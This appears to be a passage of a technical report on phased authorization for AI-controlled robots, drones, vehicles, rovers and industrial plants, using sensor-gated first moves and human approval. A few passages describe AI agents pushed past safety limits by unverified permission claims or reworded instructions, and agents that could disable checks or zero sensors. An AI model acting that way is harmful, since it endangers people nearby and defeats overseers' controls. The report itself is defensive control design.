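Withdrawal during a phase takes time to reach the motors, and Gill-Lakhowal recommends documenting the delay. A half-second delay lets the robot travel another 0.2 metres before it begins to brake. If the message never arrives, the robot still stops at the end of its envelope. This safeguard is adequate for a small first move but much less so for the last phase of the tank's three-phase plan, which covers 68% of the action. In a long phase, the valve controller can require a renewal signal from the gate every few seconds and close the valve if one is missing. The signal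 should extend only the grant's duration, not the amount of steam it allows.

### Human approval

A person at a gate can know things that no sensor reports, such as that a cleaning crew is about to enter the area or that the batch is no longer needed. Das therefore lets an agent propose a consequential physical command but advises against making an agent the only checker of that command. The command fails if a required second approval is missing.

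The approval has to go directly from the person to the gate. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) tested language models that control physical devices. In 58 of 60 episodes, one of them, Mistral Small 24B, correctly refused a bare instruction to unlock something. When the instruction came with an unverified claim of permission, it unlocked in 53 of 60. A signed approval that the gate can verify avoids this weakness.

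Human approval becomes less useful when people have to give it often. The evidence comes from software, where a wrong command may be easier to miss than a moving robot. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but most of those requests are probably harmless, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic alternative. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Participants who reviewed an agent's requests approved 40% of the actions that went beyond what it should have done.

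Attention also declines with repetition. According to Hyrax, a website that reported on Anthropic's testing, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers of AI-written code approved more over time while writing 28% fewer comments. Some of this may be justified trust, but the drop in effort is too large for trust alone to explain, according to the paper.

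Phased authorization could make the problem worse by multiplying the decisions. If a plant heats 20 tanks a day in 17 phases each, a person who approves every phase makes 340 decisions a day, nearly all routine, compared with 20 for approving each plan as a whole. The gate can release ordinary phases on sensor evidence and call a person for an unfamiliar action, an indeterminate result or a phase whose failure would have serious consequences.

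The person should see the prediction, the readings, the worst credible result and the deadline set by the hold. If nobody answers in time, the equipment goes to its exit. A person may always stop the action, but approval alone should not replace a missing measurement. If someone walks to the tank and reads a separate thermometer, the gate can record and check that reading as a new observation, like any other.

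## Worked designs for robots, drones and vehicles

How the limits, sensors and gate work together depends on the machine. A drone can test its motors before takeoff, but a robot arm usually has to touch an object to measure much about it. The table gives a design for each of six situations, with illustrative numbers. Most of the checks come from older practice with conventional machines.

| Situation | First move | Envelope | Confirming sensor | Release rule | Hold | Main weakness |
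|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm above a box | Lower the gripper until it touches | 10 mm/s, stop at 5 N | Force sensor in the wrist | Contact within 3 mm of the predicted height | Stop and keep any grip | May miss a hand beside the box |
| Drone on the ground | Spin the motors at idle | Too slow to lift off | Speed reading from each motor | Every motor within its range | Stay on the ground | Speed doesn't prove thrust |
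| Drone ready for a mission | Hover low | 2.5 m high for 20 seconds, nobody nearby | Height, position and power readings | Steady position and expected power | Hover, then land | Wind may be stronger higher up |
| Car at a blocked view | Edge forward | 0.2 m at 0.5 m/s | Camera at the front corner | Road clear for about 70 m | Stand still | The view is soon out of date |
| Rover on sand | Drive a short step | 0.5 m of wheel rotation | Cameras that measure actual movement | Slip below 20% | Stand still | The next step may be softer |
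| Robotaxi after hitting something | None | No movement | Cameras and a person | Proof that nobody is under or beside the car | Stand still | Blocks the road |

### Robot arms

A guarded move continues until a sensor detects contact, then stops. It is useful when the robot doesn't know exactly where a surface is. The arm can travel quickly to about 20 mm above the box and cover the remaining distance slowly.

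The force keeps rising after contact because the arm needs time to stop. A cautious estimate of the peak force is

$$F = F_0 + k\left(v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}\right)$$

where *F*₀ is the force that triggers the stop, *k* is the stiffness of whatever the gripper touches, and the bracket is the distance the arm travels before it stops. Take a trigger of 5 N, a delay of 0.02 seconds, braking at 1 m/s² and a rubber seal with a stiffness of 50 N/mm. At 10 mm/s the arm travels another 0.25 mm and the force peaks at 17.5 N. At 50 mm/s it travels another 2.25 mm and the force reaches about 118 N, enough to tear the seal that fails at 80 N.

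Hard surfaces need more care. Against a steel plate with a stiffness of 500 N/mm, an arm moving at only 10 mm/s produces a contact force of 130 N. A soft gripper pad with a stiffness of 20 N/mm reduces this to about 10 N without slowing the arm further.

The gate then compares the height of the contact with the agent's prediction. If the agent predicted that the gripper would touch the box after descending 120 mm, contact at 108 mm means something is on top of the box or it is the wrong box. The arm stops at 123 mm even if there is no contact. The agent must not be able to reset the force sensor to zero, because a sensor zeroed while the gripper is pressing on something will underestimate the force.

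Next, the gripper closes with a force of about 10 N, and the gate checks whether the distance between the gripper's fingers matches the width of the box. If it does, the gripper tightens to 60 N and lifts the box by 3 mm. The scale under the table must then show the predicted 40 N drop in load, within the tolerance set earlier.

This short lift shows that a 60 N grip can carry 40 N, but the box might be about to slip. Transport adds to the load whenever the arm accelerates upwards or brakes while lowering. The gripper can add a margin by tightening to 90 N, if the box can withstand it. Friction is roughly proportional to grip, so the fingers can now carry at least 60 N. That leaves 20 N, enough to accelerate the box of about 4 kg at nearly 5 m/s². The next grant can limit the arm's acceleration to 3 m/s².

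Protecting people's hands is harder. Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI* describes a 2022 accident in which a chess-playing robot broke a child's finger. The child's hand was still there when the robot made its move. The height check would probably detect a finger on top of a chess piece, but not one beside it. The first grip therefore has to be light enough not to injure a finger, and the width check has to happen before the gripper tightens.

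The full sequence adds about six seconds to each pick, or 100 minutes a day for a robot that makes 1,000 picks. A warehouse might use the full sequence only for unfamiliar objects but apply the force limits to every object.

An AI model can still choose the object and the path, as long as a separate controller enforces the slow approach and the stop on contact. If a vision-language-action model commanded a fast descent, the controller would make it slow. Julio's *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation* describes a similar division in software called xZane. A language model proposes an action, and a fixed set of rules checks it against the limits declared for the device. A second layer can stop the device based on its sensor readings alone, and the model can't override that layer. Julio has run the software on a small mobile robot, a television and a robot vacuum cleaner,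 with models that included Claude, GPT and Gemini.

xZane limits each action but doesn't make the next one depend on a measured effect, so it would need a gate as well. Julio gives no error rates. Another developer replied that rewording an instruction had pushed a robot outside its safe limits in 44 of 50 comparisons, although the wording looked harmless. This supports checking the action rather than the text. The same developer's own safety check is triggered in about 4% of harmless episodes. At that rate, a robot making 1,000 picks a day would stop unnecessarily about 40 times.

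### Drones

If one motor fails to start, the others lift their side of the drone and flip it over. ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, can prevent this by checking motor speeds before takeoff. The motors first spin at idle, which is too slow for flight. ArduPilot's *Setting Motor Range* gives an example in which the motors idle at 9% of their range and the minimum for flight is 12%.

The operator sets a minimum motor speed slightly below idle. According to ArduPilot's *Damaged Motor/Prop Takeoff Prevention*, the autopilot doesn't pass on throttle increases while the measured speed is below it. An optional maximum can reveal a missing or loose propeller, because a motor spins faster without its normal load. The check should cover each motor separately, since one dead motor out of eight lowers the average speed by only an eighth.

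This is very close to a gate, and the hold is to stay on the ground. Missing readings also block takeoff, and users have reported false holds when the motors were turning but their speed readings didn't reach the check. The minimum speed also needs to allow for normal variation. A configuration on Code Climate sets it at 1,400 revolutions per minute (rpm) for one small drone, which is roughly that drone's expected idle speed, so a slight dip could keep a healthy drone on the ground.

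ArduPilot applies the check whether a person or an AI agent commands the takeoff. An agent with access to the settings could switch the check off, so the gate has to block changes to those settings.

Motor speed also doesn't prove thrust, because a propeller fitted upside down can turn at the right speed and still lift poorly. The autopilot should therefore cut the motors if the drone tilts noticeably while its landing gear is still on the ground, and the first flight should be a low hover.

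Autopilots already have settings that suit such a hover. PX4, another open-source autopilot, climbs to 2.5 metres at 1.5 m/s by default, according to its manual page *Takeoff Mode (Multicopter)*. A 2 kg drone that falls from that height hits the ground with about 49 joules, compared with about 980 joules from 50 metres if air resistance were negligible. Even 49 joules can injure someone, so people must stay clear. The hover shouldn't be much lower, because air pushed against the ground gives extra lift and makes the drone seem stronger than it is. PX4 also divides takeoff into four stages (spool-up, ready for takeoff, ramp-up and flight), so a gate's checks could go between them.

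During a 20-second hover, the gate can check whether the drone holds its position to within half a metre and uses the expected power. The power needed to hover rises roughly with weight to the power of 1.5, so a drone 20% heavier than expected needs about 31% more, and a battery that should last 20 minutes will last only about 15. The gate can use the power reading to shorten or refuse the mission while the drone is still above its takeoff point.

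The hover can't show how strong the wind is at 50 metres, so the next phase should be only part of the climb, with enough battery left to land from each height.

### The Ingenuity helicopter

Nobody could repair NASA's Ingenuity helicopter on Mars, so its team tested the rotors in stages before the first flight in April 2021. Engineers on Earth commanded the stages, and no AI agent was involved.

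Ingenuity unlocked its blades on 7 April and then turned them at 50 rpm, as Space Explored's *Ingenuity Flight Delayed after high-speed spin test ends early* reports. The next test, on 9 April, was meant to spin them at flight speed, about 2,400 rpm, without leaving the ground, but it ended early. According to NASA's *Mars Helicopter Flight Delayed to No Earlier than April 14* (2021), a watchdog timer, which stops a sequence that doesn't reach an expected step on time, expired as the flight computer tried to switch from "pre-flight" to "flight" mode. The helicopter remained safe on the ground and sent its data to Earth.

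The slow test could not have revealed this fault, because it didn't include the switch to flight mode. It was also a poor test of the rotor's strength, because the loads on a rotor rise with the square of its speed. At 50 rpm they were only about 1/2,300 of those at 2,400 rpm, so the test could show little more than whether the blades turned freely. A first move should therefore include the software mode changes that the full action needs, as well as a small amount of movement.

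Ingenuity's team added a few commands to the flight sequence to deal with the spin-test problem, according to Space Explored's *Mars Helicopter Ingenuity completes high-speed spin test after last week's complications*. *NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity aces troublesome spin test* reports that the helicopter passed the full-speed test on 16 April and flew on 19 April. The first flight had been due on 11 April, according to FOX6's *NASA delays first flight attempt for Mars helicopter Ingenuity*, so the delay was eight days, a minor setback compared with a possible failure in the air.

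Confirmation from an earlier test no longer applies once an action goes beyond the conditions of that test. When the Martian atmosphere thinned with the seasons, Ingenuity needed a higher rotor speed, so NASA again began with a test on the ground, this time at 2,800 rpm.

### Vehicles at a blocked view

A driver who can't see past a parked van edges forward until the road comes into view. A self-driving car can do the same in short steps. At 0.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.25 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², it stops within about 0.16 metres.

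Whether this is safe depends largely on where the camera is. Suppose the camera is a distance *s* behind the line of the van's outer side, the van's corner is *w* metres to one side of the camera, and the middle of the traffic lane is *L* metres beyond the van. The camera can then see this far along the lane:

$$x = w\,\frac{s+L}{s}$$

With *w* = 3 metres and *L* = 2 metres, the camera sees 9 metres along the lane when it is 1 metre behind the line, and 63 metres when it is 0.1 metres behind. If the car needs 5 seconds to cross and traffic approaches at 50 km/h, the lane must be clear for about 70 metres. To see that far, the camera has to be almost level with the van's outer side.

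If the AI-driven car's camera is on the roof, 2 metres behind the front bumper, the bumper will extend 1.9 metres beyond the van by the time the camera can see past the van. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of the lane passes only 1.1 metres from the van, so it would hit the bumper. A camera at the front corner gets the same view before the AI-driven car enters the lane. With only a roof camera, edging forward is not a tolerable first move, and the AI-driven car needs an external camera or another route.

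Cyclists are harder to see in time. With the front camera 0.1 metres behind the line, a cyclist half a metre from the van comes into view at only 18 metres. The gate must check the strip next to the van separately before it lets the car move further.

A clear view also goes out of date quickly. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes a crash near an elementary school involving an unoccupied self-driving car. A student had got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane, walked towards the front of that car, and entered the road. Queued cars block the view into each gap between them, so finding one gap clear doesn't show that the next is clear.

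For example, a child who steps out 1 metre from a car's path and walks at 1.5 m/s reaches the path in about 0.67 seconds. With a delay of 0.25 seconds and hard braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop in that time only from about 12 km/h or less. The car should therefore drive slowly along the whole queue, and emergency braking must remain available without a grant.

### Mars rovers

On sand, a rover's wheels can turn without moving it far. The slip is

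$$S = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{observed}}}{d_{\text{commanded}}}$$

If the wheels turn far enough to cover 0.5 metres but the rover moves only 0.2 metres, the slip is 60%. Wheel sensors can't detect this because the wheels did turn as commanded. The rover can measure its actual movement with visual odometry, which compares camera images taken before and after a short drive. If visual odometry is accurate to 2 cm, its error over a 0.5-metre step changes the calculated slip by at most 4 percentage points.

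A gate could release a rover's next step when wheel slip is below 20% and otherwise stop the wheels. Short steps also limit how deeply the wheels can dig before anyone notices. If the gate checked every 10 metres instead of every half metre, the wheels could spin in place for twenty times as long. The steps should not grow after a few successes, because a crust like the one that trapped the Mars rover Spirit can give way without warning.

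In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover completed the first AI-planned drives on another planet. It covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from JPL, which operates the rover. Anthropic's model Claude analysed orbital images and slope data. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the model joined ten-metre segments into a route, then criticized and revised its own plan.

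Before each drive, engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. According to JPL, this checked that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says the simulation also predicted the rover's positions and any hazards along the route.

The engineers also reviewed the route and made minor changes. Their review was valuable because they had images from the ground that Claude had not seen. These gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor, so they divided that part of the route more finely.

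While driving, Perseverance had some protection from its navigation system, AutoNav, which helps it steer around obstacles between waypoints. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the rover evaluating several paths. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports any slip measurements or a check that released the route one segment at a time. The drives are good evidence that Claude could plan a usable route, but not an example of phased authorization.

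A gate for such drives would have to be on the rover. Anthropic puts the signal delay at about 20 minutes each way. The second drive had about 25 ten-metre segments, so waiting for permission from Earth between them would have added 16 hours to a two-and-a-half-hour drive. An onboard gate could compare the images within each segment and contact Earth only when the slip was too high.

### The Cruise collision

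On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her too, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. The main technical account is a partly redacted analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. It is part of an investigation report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a California regulator. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, advises readers to assume that the analysis presents Cruise as favourably as possible.

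The car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). Its front left wheel ran over her, and it stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

Cruise's software chose its response partly based on where the impact had occurred, which it inferred from the positions of objects it had tracked just before the collision. The pedestrian was largely hidden from the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. They detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software wrongly identified a side impact. It therefore pulled the car over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

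A second error, in the car's map, contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover was supposed to end, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong. The failure to recognize the pedestrian did not affect the car's choice to move, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a person. Its rules therefore allowed the car to move by itself after hitting what it treated as a person.

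The pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). According to Luu's notes on the report, the car stopped early because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which it misdiagnosed as a failed wheel-speed sensor. Stopping was still right, and a gate should hold whenever the wheel speeds don't match, whether or not it has identified the cause.

### What a short first movement would have detected

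A gate could have prevented most of the dragging by limiting the car to the warehouse robot's first move, 0.3 metres at 0.4 m/s, and then blocking the next phase. This would have required a sensor that could detect a person under the car within that distance.

The wheel readings would probably have come too late. The traction control system first reacted about two seconds after the car moved off, and the difference in wheel rotation triggered a stop about two seconds after that. A first move of 0.3 metres would have been over in less than a second. The wheels might also not have slipped at such a low speed, in which case the gate could have taken normal wheel readings as confirmation and released the next phase.

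The force needed to move the car is another possible signal, but it is ambiguous. A 1,700 kg car needs roughly 170 N to roll slowly on a level road. Dragging a 60 kg person along the road might add about 350 N, but so would a 2% slope. The gate would need accurate measurements of the slope and the car's acceleration to distinguish the two.

Cameras were a better source, because the left side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. A camera or contact sensor under the car would have been even closer to the hazard.

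These better sensors all work while the car is stationary. A first move is worth its risk only if it provides evidence that the machine can't get while standing still. Here it would have provided little, and its worst credible result was severe, since even 0.3 metres can move a wheel onto someone or crush a trapped limb. A short movement would have been far less harmful than the actual pullover, but still unacceptable.

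After such a collision, the car's first phase should be to observe without moving. Koopman argues that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone under the car, must be clear before the car attempts to move. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would not have continued without investigating. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered 950 vehicle systems, describes a software update that would have kept the car stationary.

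The gate should require positive evidence that the space under and around the car is empty. Correcting how the software classifies this one kind of impact is not enough, because it may misclassify another. The car had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute but lost her just before the impact. When a person disappears from the sensors next to a collision, the car lacks evidence that the space is empty, so it should stay in its hold.

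Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could have helped, but the car had already started pulling over without waiting for them. But a remote worker's approval alone would be weak evidence. Cruise first classed the crash as minor because its remote assistance team had described it that way. So the gate should also require a clear view under the car or confirmation from someone at the scene.

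This hold can last a long time. Emergency responders reached the car about eight minutes after the collision and asked the remote staff to keep it in place. A parked car can wait that long, though it blocks a lane. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to move its cars out of the way quickly. Clearing the road is a reasonable aim when a car has stopped only because a traffic signal is dark, but it has to wait after a collision with a person or an unidentified object. If staying is dangerous, for example because the car is on fire, someone who can see the whole scene should decide whether to move it.

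## Worked designs for industrial processes

Industrial plants are easier to control in phases than vehicles because they have fixed sensors and can usually wait. However, they can store energy out of sight, so a plant may appear stable while the danger grows. The table describes six designs under the same headings as the table for mobile machines. The first five come from practice with human operators and conventional automation.

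| Situation | First move | Envelope | Confirming sensor | Release rule | Hold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor with a delayed start | Add 8% of the reagent | Pump locked after that amount | Heat balance or infrared probe | Most of the added reagent has reacted | Feed off, stirring and cooling on | The reaction may stall later |
| Nuclear core below criticality | Withdraw the control rods slightly | At most half the predicted distance to criticality | Neutron counters | Count has settled and matches the prediction | Rods still | Early predictions can be far out |
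| Nuclear reactor raising its power | Run at low power | Power limit, with a trip just above it | Flow and temperature of the coolant | Measured heat matches the neutron reading | Stay at that power | Some faults appear only at higher power |
| Collider with an empty ring | Inject one weak bunch | Fewer than 10¹¹ protons | Beam monitor in the ring | Beam still circulating | Inject nothing more | A weak beam doesn't show the effects of a strong one |
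| Collider after a long shutdown | Run with a few bunches | Fixed number of bunches | Beam-loss monitors and system checks | Minimum hours and a completed checklist | Repeat the same number | Slow, and depends on expert review |
| Cooling plant | Change one setpoint by 1 °C | Limits on each step and on the total | Thermometer in the cooled room | Predicted change has appeared | Keep the setpoint, or restore the old one | The effect takes hours |

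### Starting a chemical reaction

A Grignard reaction combines magnesium with an organic halide, a carbon compound containing chlorine, bromine or iodine. The reaction releases a lot of heat but may not start when the halide is added. Unreacted halide stays in the vessel and can release its heat all at once later.

Chemists already run Grignard reactions in two phases. According to Mettler Toledo's *Progression of a Grignard Reaction*, they typically put magnesium and a solvent in the reactor, add less than 10% of the halide, heat the mixture to its boiling point, and wait for a temperature rise that shows the reaction has started. They add the rest of the halide only after that rise.

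Suppose a 1,000 kg batch would warm by 200 °C if all the halide reacted and no heat escaped, a release of about 360 megajoules (MJ). If the reaction starts suddenly after 10% of the halide has gone in, it releases 36 MJ, enough to boil off roughly 90 kg of a common solvent such as tetrahydrofuran. If the pump instead runs for one hour of a planned two-hour feed without any reaction, half the halide has built up unreacted. A sudden start could then boil off about 440 kg of solvent, which may be far more than a condenser sized for normal operation can handle. The research paper *Preparation of Grignard Reagents* lists the possible results as excess pressure, discharge of the contents and explosion.

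The feed rate determines how fast this stock builds up. *Thermal Hazards of Synthesizing a Grignard Reagent under Different Dosing Rates* (2022) measured the heat released at rates from 0.5 to 2 grams a minute and found that slower feeding reduced the risk. Feeding for 30 minutes without a reaction would leave 15 grams of unreacted halide at the lowest rate and 60 grams at the highest. Slow feeding also keeps the stock smaller after the reaction starts. If each gram takes about five minutes to react, the vessel holds around 2.5 grams of unreacted halide at the lowest rate and 10 grams at the highest.

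However, the temperature rise is a poor way to confirm that the reaction has started. Mettler Toledo's *Preparation of Grignard Reagents* notes that the rise is hard to detect when the solvent is already boiling, because extra heat then produces more vapour instead of a higher temperature. Heat from the reactor's jacket can also look like heat from the reaction, so the gate should keep the jacket steady while it takes readings. The research paper notes that in production equipment it can be difficult to tell whether the reaction has started, and its method uses an infrared probe to identify the start definitively. Mettler Toledo sells such probes, so it has an interest in promoting the method.

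The reaction can also stall during the main feed and start again later, so a single confirmation isn't enough. Kryk, Hessel and Schmitt, in *Improvement of process safety and efficiency of Grignard reactions by real-time monitoring*, describe a method that uses heat and mass balances to detect both the start and any build-up of halide. They tested it in a miniature plant. In its simplest form, the unreacted share of the batch is

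$$A = f - \frac{Q}{Q_{\text{total}}}$$

where *f* is the fraction of halide fed so far, *Q* the heat released so far, and *Q*<sub>total</sub> the heat of the complete reaction. After 30% of the feed, the example batch should have released 108 MJ. If it has released only 72 MJ, a tenth of all the halide is still unreacted, and the gate should stop the pump.

This calculation becomes less precise as the batch proceeds. A 5% error in the measured heat corresponds to about 1% of the batch at this point but to 4.5% near the end. The gate can check the result by pausing the feed. If little halide has built up, the heat release soon fades. If it continues at full strength, the vessel still holds a large amount of halide.

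If the reaction doesn't start, the hold keeps the feed off and the stirring and cooling on. Adding more halide to start it is the most dangerous response. Extra heat or a chemical activator may work, but either could set off all the unreacted material already in the vessel, so using one requires a new proposal that accounts for that material. The American Chemical Society's *Grignard Reaction* (2025) advises having an explicit initiation plan for large batches. It also suggests considering magnesium–halogen exchange, a different route to the same product that is often easier to control.

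### The approach to criticality

In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split atoms, which releases more neutrons. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. When *k* is 1, the chain reaction just sustains itself and the reactor is critical. When *k* is below 1, a separate neutron source maintains a small neutron population, and the count rate on a detector is proportional to 1/(1 − *k*). The count rate therefore grows without limit as *k* approaches 1, and its inverse falls to zero.

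Operators plot the inverse count against the control rod position or the amount of fuel, then extend the line to zero to estimate where the reactor will become critical. They use this estimate to limit the next step. A university teaching text by BME (2020) allows operators to add only a small fraction of the predicted remaining fuel after each extrapolation. A common rule is to go no more than halfway to the predicted critical point.

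The first two columns below come from an example in *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy training handbook. The inverse count is relative to the starting count. Each prediction extends a straight line through the latest two points.

| Rods withdrawn (inches) | Counts per second | Inverse count | Predicted critical position | Halfway limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1 | – | – |
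| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22.0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.1 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.2 | 12.6 |

The handbook puts criticality at about 13 inches of rod withdrawal, but extrapolating from the first two points gives 22. A control rod typically has less effect near the end of its travel than in the middle, so the response strengthens after the first step. An operator who went three-quarters of the way to the first prediction would withdraw the rods to 17 inches, well past criticality. Under the halfway rule, the operator would stop at 12, about an inch short. A gate should therefore require several small steps before it relies on the halfway rule.

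The rule also predicts the result of each step. In another worked example, *Subcritical Multiplication* shows that halving the distance to criticality, measured in *k*, doubles the count from 42 to 83 per second. If a halfway step doubles the count, the extrapolation was about right. In the table, going straight from 2 to 12 inches would raise the count ninefold, which would signal to the gate that criticality was much closer than predicted.

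A training exercise by Sandia (2012), a US national laboratory, shows the rule in use. With 1,022 fuel rods in place, one detector's counts predicted criticality at 1,055.75 rods, so halfway was 1,038.88. The next load brought the total to 1,039, and the count rose from 48,744 to 98,406, about double. The following step, to 1,047 rods, also stayed within the limit. The last step, to 1,055, stayed below the predicted critical number of 1,058.71 but went about two rods past halfway, so a gate that enforced the rule strictly would have refused it.

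As with the tank, each reading has to settle first. *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, from the same handbook, says the neutron population typically settles within one to two minutes, but takes longer close to criticality. A reading taken too soon is too low, which makes criticality seem further away. If an operator read 170 counts instead of 192 at 10 inches, the predicted critical position would move from 13.3 to 14.8 inches and the halfway limit from 11.7 to 12.4. The gate should therefore wait until successive counts agree instead of using a fixed delay.

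Counts that don't come from the core have a similar effect, because they hide part of the rise. The 1953 *Procedure for Critical Experiment* begins with two five-minute background counts and notes that electrical switches were producing spurious counts. It predicts a critical mass of 715 grams, give or take 50. It allows shorter measurements as the count rate rises, provided they remain statistically accurate.

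During a hold, the rods stay where they are, because a reactor below criticality settles at a steady neutron count. The emergency rods, which can stop the chain reaction at any moment, are a safety function, so the gate does not control them.

### Power plateaus

The inverse count is no longer useful once the reactor is critical, because a critical reactor can run steadily at almost any power. Commissioning teams therefore raise the power of a new reactor in plateaus and compare other measurements at each one.

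A heat balance is one such comparison. If 100 kg of water a second passes through the core and warms by 10 °C, it carries away about 4.2 megawatts of heat. If the neutron detectors indicate only 3.5 megawatts, the true power is 20% higher than indicated, and an emergency trip set at 110% of full power would not act until true power reached 132%. Finding this calibration error at a low plateau lets the team correct it before it could defeat the trip at full power.

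Testing at one power plateau can't detect a problem that appears only at higher power, such as a pump that vibrates at full flow. So the next plateau has to be close enough that the reactor could tolerate the problem when it first appears.

### The Large Hadron Collider's low-intensity beam

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN sends two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring. At the design energy, each full beam stores 360 MJ, the energy of about 80 kg of explosives, according to Wenninger's *Machine Protection and Operation for LHC*. The beams arrive in bunches from a smaller accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS). Each proton has much less energy at that stage, but 2 × 10¹² of them can still damage copper.

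CERN therefore injects high-intensity beam only when a low-intensity beam is already circulating. The weak beam shows that the magnets and other main settings are right. If they are wrong, the protons hit the equipment within a turn or so, but there are too few to damage it. Wenninger (2007) puts this pilot bunch at 5 × 10⁹ protons. A superconducting magnet could absorb all of them and stay superconducting, with a safety margin of about a factor of two.

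Kain, Wenninger and Schmidt (2009), in *Safe Machine Parameters*, specify the signals that enforce the rule. A "beam presence flag" is true only when the LHC contains circulating beam. A "probe beam flag" is true only when the beam waiting in the SPS is below a set intensity. If the LHC is empty, the SPS can release beam only when the probe beam flag is true. Kain and colleagues required the intensity threshold to stay below 10¹¹ protons and expected it to lie between 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ in normal operation. CERN's *SPS probe beam threshold*, an undated operational note, gives the threshold as 10¹¹, which is twenty times the intensity of the pilot bunch and a twentieth of the intensity that damages copper.

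For high-intensity beam, the interlock also checks that all other protections are on. Engineers may temporarily mask some interlocks while they set up the machine with low-intensity beams. The SPS can't send a high-intensity beam until a further flag shows that the LHC has left this setup mode.

### How CERN protects the measurement

The beam presence flag originally came from sensors that CERN had designed to measure beam current. *First Experiences of Beam Presence Detection Based on Dedicated Beam Position Monitors*, by Jalal, Gabourin and colleagues, explains that these sensors didn't meet all the requirements for a protection system. In 2011 CERN replaced them with a dedicated system that detects about 2 × 10⁹ charges or more. Four separate channels monitor each beam, and the flag becomes true only when all four detect beam. The earlier arrangement used majority votes, so the flag could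 be true even when a sensor correctly detected no beam.

*The LHC Beam Presence Flag System*, by Gasior and Bogey, describes new electronics that have no remote control or adjustable parts and take only the beam signals as inputs, so an intruder or AI agent on the control network would have no settings to change. The circuit is deliberately slower to report that beam is present than to report its loss. Reporting presence takes around a tenth of a second, so a brief electrical disturbance can't trigger it. Reporting loss takes at most about 270 microseconds, or three turns of the ring. If a required supply voltage fails, the output goes to false.

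Kain and colleagues require updates at least a thousand times a second because a pilot beam could disappear just before the next injection. In phased authorization, too, a confirmed condition may need to hold until the next phase starts. A warm tank will probably stay warm for a minute, but a circulating beam may be lost in that time.

### A false release in 2021

The rule failed during a pilot run in 2021. CERN's *231st Meeting of the Machine Protection Panel* (2022) traces the failure to a software upgrade of the sensor that measures beam intensity in the SPS. The sensor was supposed to report in units of 10⁸ charges, but after the upgrade it used units of 10¹⁰. The interlock still assumed the smaller unit, so it read every beam as a hundred times weaker than it was. A normal bunch of 1.1 × 10¹¹ protons registered as 1.1 × 10⁹, well under the threshold. The probe beam flag stayed true,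 and the interlock allowed a normal beam into the empty ring.

The interlock had two input channels, but the same sensor fed both. The panel approved a second, different sensor for one of them. It also changed the logic to use the higher of the two readings instead of the first valid one, so a sensor that reads too low can no longer release a strong beam by itself.

A weak beam also needs checks. In 2024, operators injected a pilot bunch while the power supply for one LHC magnet was off. CERN (2024) decided to document this as a major machine protection event and to add a new interlock check. The low intensity limits the damage from such a mistake, but the system should still not make the first move when a known precondition is not met.

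### Raising the intensity after a shutdown

After each long shutdown, CERN raises the number of bunches in the LHC in steps, holding at each one, because a circulating pilot bunch can't show whether the machine can handle thousands of full-strength bunches. CERN's *234th Meeting of the Machine Protection Panel* (2023) gives the steps for two years.

| | 2022 | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bunches | 3–12, 75, 300, 600, 900, 1,200, 1,800, 2,400 | 3–12, 75, 400, 900, 1,200, 1,800, 2,400 |
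| Minimum time with stable beams at each step | 20 hours | 15 hours |
| Minimum number of fills at each step | 3 | 2 |
| Shortest possible total | 15 days | 10 days |

Specialists complete a checklist before each increase. In 2022, approval typically took 8 to 10 hours after the last fill of a step. The beams caused no damage, and the teams found a significant number of faults that would have weakened the protection systems. For 2023, the panel combined the checklists for the first two steps to reduce the teams' workload, but kept the minimum hours and fills for both.

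The schedule keeps some changes separate. In 2022, CERN raised the number of bunches before raising the number of protons in each bunch. If losses had increased during the first stage, the teams would have known that stronger bunches weren't the cause. Permission also lapses after a technical stop, because work on the equipment may have changed the conditions of the earlier tests. The collider must then repeat an intermediate step, which the panel set at 400 bunches for 2023.

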